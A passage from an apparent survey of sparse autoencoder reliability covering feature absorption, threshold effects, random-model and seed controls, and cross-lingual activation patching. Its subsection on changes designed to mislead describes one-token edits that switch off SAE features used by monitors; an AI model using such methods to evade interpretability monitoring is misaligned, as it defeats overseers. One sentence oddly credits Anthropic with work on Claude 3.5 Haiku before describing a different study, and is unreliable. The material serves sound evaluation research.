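Karne's cases all start from a particular sentence. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features respond to new texts that resemble their usual ones. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on such texts, and estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature. Ten are those with the strongest activation, and the other five are a sample in which stronger activations are more likely to appear.
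2. Show these passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study and check whether the feature is active.
4. Divide the number of texts that activate the feature by the number written.

For example, a passage about the price of a rare Japanese watermelon might lead to a new text about the ingredients for a watermelon sorbet. The new texts keep what the examples have in common but don't paraphrase any of them. GPT-4.1-mini isn't given a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automatically written labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

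The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some that were easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Their low sensitivity would not be apparent from their top passages.

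A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features rather than the imitations.

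Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the dictionary. They left out features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often went inactive when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. The results therefore mostly exclude rare features and those that depend on a long context, and such features may well be less reliable.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE. One reason may be that features in a larger dictionary are more specific, so each covers fewer of the ways a concept can appear.

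### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Changing "lion" to "Lion" keeps the meaning but switches from one feature to the other, so someone monitoring only the lowercase feature would miss "Lion".

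A split does little harm if the researcher knows about it, because the two features can be read together. Chanin and colleagues looked for splits by training a probe on the single most useful feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature clearly improved the probe. The same method could test whether smallness has separate English and French features. If it does, a probe trained on both should detect smallness across the two languages much better than a probe trained on either one.

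### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature seems to work almost everywhere. It can occur when one concept implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it starts with S. The SAE then learns a feature for "short" that also represents "starts with S", and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word.

The SAE's training loss explains why. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the model's activations contain $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. An SAE could represent this in two ways:

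- Separate features: one feature outputs $\mathbf{s}$ and the other outputs $\mathbf{w}$, each with activation 1. The penalty on activation, which multiplies each activation by the length of its output direction, is $1 + 1 = 2$.
- Absorption: the feature for "short" outputs $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ by itself, with activation 1. This direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

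The autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the loss by reducing the sparsity penalty. The general feature can still respond to other words that start with S. If its encoder direction is $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$, its score is 1 when only $\mathbf{s}$ is present and 0 on $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$.

Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one direction occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the feature for the specific one.

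They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. When they asked the model for the word's first letter and switched features off one at a time, the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" part of that feature's output direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model had the information about the first letter, but the SAE had stored it in the "short" feature.

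The same could happen with wordings. A general feature for smallness might be active on "tiny" and "minuscule" but not on "petit", because a separate feature for "petit" already includes smallness. The auditor would see a miss even though the model represents smallness the same way for all three words.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases in which several features share the general concept.

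Absorption may explain some of Karne's misses, since the SAEs in that study have few active features. It fits the gap between the two Serbian scripts less well, because absorption requires the SAE to learn a more specific feature, and Serbian Cyrillic text is probably rare in its training data. A simpler possibility is that the right feature responds more weakly to Cyrillic and falls below its threshold. The scores could help distinguish the two explanations, since a weakly activated feature should score just below its threshold. If absorption is the cause, another active feature should have an output direction that contains the missing concept.

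### Dropping below the cutoff

A feature can also go inactive on a paraphrase because it was only just active on the original wording. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so a small change in the ranking can turn one off. Huang and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, using an SAE that keeps 128 features. The original text says that ad blockers are "often painted as the enemy" of online publishers, and the paraphrase says that publishers frequently see them as adversaries. One feature fell from rank 128 on the original to rank 134 on the paraphrase, below the cutoff.

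This example shows how small a shift can make a feature drop out of the top 128, but it doesn't show that the feature was active to begin with. A TopK SAE also sets negative scores to zero, and the lowest of the top 128 scores are often negative, so the feature may have been inactive on both texts. Huang and colleagues count only features that were active on the original text in the miss rates they report.

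SAEs with a fixed threshold for each feature have a similar weakness. In one such SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the 10% of active features closest to their thresholds went inactive on 61.8% of paraphrases, compared with 1.5% for the 10% furthest above their thresholds. The SAEs in Karne's results also use fixed thresholds, so this weakness may affect those results. An auditor could use how far a feature is above its threshold as a rough sign of how likely it is to stay active on a paraphrase.

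It is less clear whether allowing more active features helps or hurts. Huang and colleagues found that rare features became less reliable as the limit on active features rose, while Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of a text before applying the SAE, although the SAE had learned to reconstruct single tokens. They also compared features within a fixed frequency range, which may contain different features when the limit changes. Neither result supports a general rule for choosing the limit.

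### Training features to survive a paraphrase

Huang and colleagues propose a repair called pairwise rank stabilization, which adds a term to the SAE's training loss. For each feature $i$ that is active on a text, the term looks at the feature's score on a paraphrase, $a_i(x')$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr).$$

$B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, and $\gamma$ is a small margin, set to 0.01. If $B(x')$ is 1.50, a feature that scores 1.45 gets a penalty of 0.06, and one that scores 1.51 or more gets none. Training therefore pushes the feature's score to stay above the scores of the features most likely to replace it.

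The share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5% on 1,712 pairs of texts not used to design the method. The reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable.

The benefit was much smaller in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the share rose from 92.9% to 94.6%, and in Gemma-2-9B it fell slightly, from 64.7% to 63.9%.

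Some of the improvement in GPT-2 may come from features being active more often. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the share of rare features that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share active on a paraphrase of a different text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between the two grew by only about one percentage point, so the features became more consistent across paraphrases but hardly more useful for distinguishing the same text from a different one. However, Huang and colleagues report that few rare features became common.

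### Changes designed to mislead

Someone trying to avoid a monitor could deliberately look for wordings that change which features fire, rather than changing them by accident as an ordinary paraphrase does. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much changing a single input token can alter an SAE's active features. They tried to change the whole set of active features, either away from the original set or towards that of an unrelated text, and separately tried to switch a single chosen feature on or off.

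The tests covered Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with texts that included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. For Gemma2-9B on the harmful requests, changing one token could reduce the overlap with the original features to between 20% and 30%, or nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. Li and colleagues could switch more than 60% of the individual features they targeted, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. Their method consistently failed to switch on the features that had responded least to the original text, and they suspect that many of these features are never active on any input.

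They also checked whether the changes affected the model itself. They trained probes on the model's activations to recognise a broad property of each set of texts, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The share of texts in which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the change, and in four of the twelve comparisons it didn't rise at all. The model's summaries of the texts also rarely reflected the new token.

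This is good evidence that the model still represented the broad property when the SAE's feature activations changed, but weaker evidence about narrower concepts. A request's details can change while the request remains harmful, and some of the features that switched may have correctly tracked those changes.

Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word with a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individually chosen features switched on or off. This fits the finding about thresholds, because the chosen features were the most or least active ones and so were probably far from their thresholds. Ordinary rewording mostly affects borderline features, but a deliberate search can also switch off strong ones. A monitor that works well on everyday paraphrases may therefore fail against someone trying to evade it.

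### Masking words during training

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* that absorption and poor performance on unfamiliar text both arise because the usual training loss lets an SAE take shortcuts based on which words and concepts tend to occur together. To counter this, they replace a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model processes the text, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. The replacement breaks up many of the usual combinations.

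They tested masking on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In SAEs with 20 active features per token, the absorption score (higher means less absorption) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma. With 80 or 160 active features, the Gemma score was slightly lower with masking. Probes that used the SAE's features also improved on eight unfamiliar datasets, by about 1.5% in Pythia and 2.4% in Gemma, but probes that used the model's activations directly were still better.

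Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test paraphrases, translations or the one-token changes that Li and colleagues used. Masking also can't separate concepts that are linked by definition. The word "short" starts with S in every context, so an SAE can still lower its sparsity penalty by absorbing the "starts with S" feature into the feature for "short".

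## Control tests with random models and repeated training

Suppose the English and French questions about "small" activate the same feature, labeled "smallness". The model may represent smallness the same way in both languages, but the result also depends on the text and the SAE. Two paraphrases often share words, and a feature that responds to a shared word will be active on both, whatever the model has learned. An SAE trained again from a different random start might have no such feature at all. Researchers test for these effects by replacing part of the setup with random numbers, or by retraining the SAE, and then repeating the measurement.

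### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They produced the random versions in three ways:

- All weights replaced: random numbers with the same mean and variance took the place of every weight matrix, including the embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer).
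- Embeddings kept: the same procedure, but with the trained embeddings and the trained output matrix left in place.
- Before training: the weights Pythia had at the very start, which its developers had published.

Another control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so even the word "small" had no consistent representation.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

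For example, the explanation for one feature from a random version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model mentions adjectives describing size, but in each of its top three passages the feature was active only on the word "small". The random layers turned the same token into similar vectors each time without having learned anything about size, and the language model that wrote the explanation added that idea. Another feature was active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

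Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. They used entropy, as Verma and colleagues did for languages, so a feature that is active on only one token scores lowest. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random versions and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

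High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, because a feature that is active on many unrelated words also has high entropy. Heap and colleagues show that a good label and a good interpretability score can come from a model with no concepts. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

This matters more for some rewordings than for others. An English sentence and its paraphrase share many words, including names, so even a random model could show a fairly high overlap between them. A Serbian sentence written in Cyrillic shares few tokens with its Latin-script version apart from numbers and punctuation, so shared words probably don't explain Karne's overlap of 0.73 between the two scripts.

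### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's output direction stays at its random starting value.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
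- Soft-frozen decoder: output directions can move, but only to within about 37 degrees of their random starting values.

The table compares a fully trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each measure. The results are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token.

| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
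| Reconstruction | Share of the variance in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Interpretability | Accuracy of predicting from a feature's label whether a text activates it | 0.90 | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) |

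In the causal editing test, moving feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs. No single version did best on all four measures, and the completely frozen versions were much worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.57 and 0.48. Across several models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training the dictionary helps, but most of the score on the last three measures doesn't depend on it.

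A test on artificial data suggests why good scores are weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one, a TopK SAE, recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

A random dictionary can also produce feature overlap between two wordings. Each feature in its frozen encoder is active when the model's vector points far enough in a random direction, so wordings with similar vectors will activate many of the same features. This overlap reflects the similarity of the model's vectors, but it doesn't show that any particular feature represents the concept. Comparing it with the overlap in a learned dictionary would show how much the learned features add.

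*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding items, for example in knowledge graphs and formal mathematics, and compares learned features with random ones as a control. Under a rule set in advance, the main claim would stand only if learned features were significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The comparison was difficult to make fair. The two dictionaries had similar average numbers of active features (122.6 and 127.8), but the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its features were never active on the sample used to set it up.

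### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they matched features using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible.

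Paulo and Belrose matched features once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

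Many of the unmatched features still made sense. One was active on definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other SAE was active on punctuation and short connecting words. So a feature for smallness that is active in both English and French might have no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same model, because the second SAE could divide the model's activations differently.

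Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that much higher consistency is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. Their measure is the average similarity between matched features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{m(i)})\right|,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a feature's output direction in one SAE and $\mathbf{d}'_{m(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the other. Their best result on a language model was 0.80, for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. On artificial data, where the SAE had exactly as many features as the data, TopK reached about 0.97.

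A score of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of features that match. It could arise if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 30% had 0.45. Song and colleagues report that about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most features had at least a fairly close match. However, their SAE was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's for the same model, they compared only output directions, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

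Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most common features and 0.51 for the rarest. An auditor looking for a rare concept would therefore have more reason to check a second seed than the overall averages suggest.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. Unstable features were more often about surface form. Explanations for 38.9% of them mentioned parts of words, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times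 as many unstable ones.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Two SAEs can describe the same plane using different pairs of axes. If two wordings both activate features in such a plane, the shared content may be real even if those features don't reappear in another run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features could still get high interpretability scores. Training SAEs with several seeds can therefore reveal features that have a convincing label but no basis in what the model learned.

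The features with the largest effect on a model's output may be less likely than others to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they switched each one off. In the five models where the problem was clearest, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each SAE reconstructed that direction with a different set of features.

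When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that had a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' findings, because the problem involves only about 1% of features. But those features could mislead a study of rewordings. The large activations often have little to do with what a text says, so a researcher who picks the most influential features in English and French might find the same ones in both languages for reasons unrelated to the concept.

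### Concepts that don't fit the SAE

Training an SAE again with a different seed won't reveal a concept that every SAE of the same type misses. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each type of SAE can find only concepts arranged in certain ways.

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active when the model's vector lies on one side of a flat boundary, so it can detect smallness cleanly only if such a boundary separates the vectors for smallness from all others. With TopK, whether a feature is active also depends on how strongly the other features respond. This makes the boundaries more flexible, but concepts still have to differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, although some concepts may need more than others.

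Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. In another test, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied.

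They also designed an SAE whose features respond to the distance from learned reference points, and it scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. Their other experiments used a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and a vision model. The results show that an SAE's design can hide a concept, but not how often this happens in large language models.

Curved arrangements cause a related problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how SAEs can "tile" a curved concept, with different features covering different values. Suppose a model places "tiny", "small" and "medium" along a curve that represents size. An SAE might have a separate feature for each part of the curve. Replacing "small" with "tiny" would then switch one feature off and another on, even though the model represents both words on the same curve. This could explain some of the misses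 in Karne's tests, since they all come from JumpReLU SAEs. Repeating the test with another type of SAE would help check this.

### Subtracting the baselines

Shared words can make a feature look stable across wordings, so raw overlap isn't enough to support a claim about concepts. Researchers should repeat the measurement on unrelated text, on a random model and with a second seed. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. It gives the number of features that two texts share when each text activates 15.

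| Setup | Reworded pair | Unrelated pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, first SAE | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Trained model, second seed | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Random model | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first SAE, the two wordings each activate 15 features and share 10, a Jaccard overlap of 0.50. Unrelated texts share 4, which leaves 6 that the general similarity of texts doesn't explain. In the random model, the reworded pair shares 2 more features than the unrelated pair, presumably because the wordings have some words in common. Subtracting these 2 from the 6 leaves 4. The same calculation for the second seed leaves 3. The evidence for shared concepts is therefore about 3 or 4 features, rather than 10.

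This subtraction is only a rough guide. The random model has its own SAE, so its 2 extra features don't correspond to any particular 2 in the trained model. The subtraction may also remove too much. Two sentences about Kennedy share his name, but a trained model may also represent who he was, which is part of their common meaning.

If a random model keeps the trained embeddings, words with similar meanings may have similar vectors, so "small" and "little" could share features before the first layer. Randomizing the embeddings too removes that similarity. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the overlap comes from the similarity of individual words.

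The average overlap matters less for a claim about one feature, such as smallness. The researcher can look for the feature's closest match in the second SAE and check whether it also activates on both "small" and "petit". If there is no close match, a probe trained on English activations and tested on French ones could still show whether the activations contain the information.

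## Swapping internal states between differently worded prompts

Even if a model's activations contain information about smallness, the model may not use it. Activation patching can test whether it does.

### How a patch works

Patching takes two runs of the same model. The source run processes a prompt about one concept, such as "The opposite of 'hot' is", and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. The target run processes a different prompt, such as the French question about "petit". When it reaches the same layer, the researcher overwrites one of its vectors with the saved one:

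$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S).$$

Here $S$ is the source prompt, $T$ is the target prompt, $j$ is the layer, and $i'$ and $i$ are the token positions in the two prompts. The two positions should play the same role, such as the last token of "hot" and the last token of "petit". The target run then continues as usual, and the researcher measures how the probabilities of the possible answers change.

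The researcher also has to choose whether to patch one layer or that layer and all later ones. After a one-layer patch, the later layers add information from the rest of the target prompt to the copied vector, which can bring back some of what the patch replaced. Patching every later layer too prevents this at the chosen token, but it is a much larger change. If the patching starts at the first layer, it is almost the same as typing the source word into the target prompt.

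If the French answer changes from "grand" to "froid", the copied state was enough to carry the concept of heat, though the model may also hold that concept elsewhere. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the concept may be at another token or spread over several, or the final token may have read the original word before the patch took effect. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, therefore warn against treating a failed patch as evidence that the information is absent from the model.

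Researchers also use patching to find the components of a circuit. Some patch only one learned direction of the activation vector, which has its own pitfalls.

### Patching "book" into "lemon"

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activations from one translation prompt into another in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five words with their translations, followed by a new word to translate. In one example, the source prompt was to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt was to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. Because both the concepts and the languages differed, the model's answer showed which of them the patch had carried over.

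They measured the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. For "shop" in French, for example, "magasin" and "boutique" would both count. They left out pairs of concepts whose translations could start with the same token.

They first patched the last token of the prompt, an opening quotation mark after which the translation begins. They did this one layer at a time for 200 pairs of prompts:

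| Patched layer | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| About 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

So the last token has information about the output language by about layer 12. It gains information about the concept later and gradually, apparently over layers 16 to 20. The model may well have represented "lemon" much earlier, at the word itself.

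Dumas and colleagues checked the first range using source prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so there was no translation task to infer. Patching from these prompts didn't impair translation up to layer 11. The last token therefore carries no information specific to the translation task by then, or at least none that later layers can't recompute.

None of these patches made "book" in Chinese the most likely answer. By the layer where the prompt's last token contains the concept, it also contains the instruction to answer in Italian. To move the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones. "Book" in Chinese then became very likely for any starting layer from 0 to 15. Patches that started later came too late, because information from the French word had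 already reached the prompt's last token.

The interchange succeeded because the state from the German word changed the concept in a French prompt, and the model still answered in Chinese. This could happen because the model represents the concept of a book separately from any language, or because it processes the patched state as a German word and translates it into Chinese.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

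To distinguish these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept from several languages. Suppose the state for the German word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, $z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{German}}$, and the same holds for other languages. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i},$$

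where $z_{\ell_i}$ is the part for language $i$. The concept remains intact and only the language part is blurred. If each language had its own state for "book" instead, the average would be a mixture that the model might not be able to translate.

The source words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the prompts asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Patching in the average state from these prompts made the correct Chinese word even more likely than patching in the state from a single German prompt. The same improvement appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

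The benefit of averaging came from mixing languages rather than from smoothing out the quirks of individual prompts. As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five prompts that had different examples but all translated from German to Italian, and found no improvement. They suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, since the model may represent a given concept more clearly in some languages than in others.

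A weakness of the main test is that Chinese was both a source language and the language of the correct answer. One of the five averaged states therefore came from a prompt containing the Chinese word for "book", so the model may have produced the answer partly by copying that word.

A second experiment avoids this problem for some languages. The model was given a list of words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and then had to define a new word. Dumas and colleagues replaced that word's state with a different concept's average state across languages, and the model defined the patched-in concept instead. They scored the definitions by how close their meaning was to BabelNet's definitions. The patched definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when asked directly, or better. This held for definitions in English and French, which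 were not among the languages averaged. Scores were similar whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so the representation doesn't seem tied to the translation task.

These results are strong evidence that much of a concept's representation is shared across languages. They don't show that concept and language are completely separate, because averaging could also work if each language had its own state for "book" and these states were close together. Dumas and colleagues allow for subtler links between concept and language. They tested only simple concepts, from a list of 200 words for things that can be pictured. Concepts that have a word in one language but not in others, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), might behave differently.

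### Why averaging improves the answers

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test in *When Meanings Meet* with 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty". They used 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at different points in its training. For each translation, they averaged over many language pairs, excluding English and both languages of the target prompt, so a French–English prompt received an average over 42 pairs. They required the whole word to be correct, because "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token.

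For most language pairs, the patched model was at least as accurate as the unpatched model translating the same concept, even early in training. This largely resolves the worry about copying, but not fully for Chinese answers, because Cantonese was still one of the source languages and nouns are often written the same way in both.

Körner and colleagues also swapped in states from prompts that only asked the model to copy an English word. For answers in Chinese or Russian, these states worked no better than states averaged over other languages, and sometimes worse. The shared state therefore doesn't appear to be simply the state of the English word.

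Native speakers then checked the patched answers and found that some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguity rather than from better translation. The French "avocat" can mean "attorney" or "avocado". The unpatched model translated it as "avocado", which was wrong according to the dataset, and the patched model translated it as "attorney". The patch resolved the ambiguity because words for "attorney" in other languages usually don't also mean "avocado". Similarly, the unpatched model left the French "tour" unchanged, while the patched model translated it as "tower".

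These cases are still evidence of a shared concept, because the model had to turn a state from other languages into the right English word. But the size of the improvement is a poor measure of how well the languages share a concept, because it partly depends on how ambiguous the original word was.

Sharing also seems weaker for rare words. Patched translations into English were more often wrong for less frequent words, and for the rarest words in French and Spanish, patching hurt more than it helped. Patching helped English answers most, then Chinese, then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. Even so, patched answers were more often at least partly right than completely wrong, with "dress" for "skirt" counted as partly right.

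### Telling content apart from instructions

A copied state may contain information about the task or the output language as well as the concept, and a patch can improve an answer through that information alone. Qian and Scherrer tested for this by varying where the patched state came from. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, and copied the state at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one. They compared this with two patches that don't carry that sentence's content, one from a different sentence's good run and one averaged over all good runs.

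In Gemma-3-4B, when the good run translated into English, patching at layer 16 instead of layer 15 brought the output much closer to the correct English translation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gain from patching rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the state from the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the state from a different one. The patch had switched the output to English without carrying over anything about the sentence, so without this comparison the jump could have been mistaken for evidence of shared meaning. At layer 17, the gain was larger with the state from the same sentence (36.1) than with the state from a different one (31.8).

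In a reading test with four answer options, patching also transferred content at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer patched states from a language in which the model answered a question correctly into one in which it answered the same question wrongly. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, it stayed at about the 25% expected from guessing. However, a state at the last token may contain only the letter of the correct option, so this test provides little evidence about whether the languages share a representation of the passage.

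The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B, with English at layer 18 and content at layer 19, and in Llama-3.1-8B, with layers 13 and 14. Dumas and colleagues also found this order, though with Italian as the output language. In Gemma, the switch came early for English and other widely used languages in Latin script, but mostly at layers 22 to 24 for other languages. Between the closely related Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, at most 12% of outputs switched. The order may also differ for other tasks. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall in which the concept came before the language.

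Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. They chose three to seven features per layer, checked by hand that these matched the languages, and removed or added them. This produced English in 0–5% of outputs, the same as without intervention, while patching the full state produced English in 76–97% of cases. So a state can have a strong and consistent effect even when no small set of features in a given SAE reproduces it.

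### Intervening on grammatical features

Features are more specific than whole states, so Anthropic swapped features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) intervened on features for grammar, such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish.

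They trained a probe for each concept in each language on activations from a middle layer, then looked for the SAE features that mattered most to each probe. Testing every feature with its own patch would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a slope:

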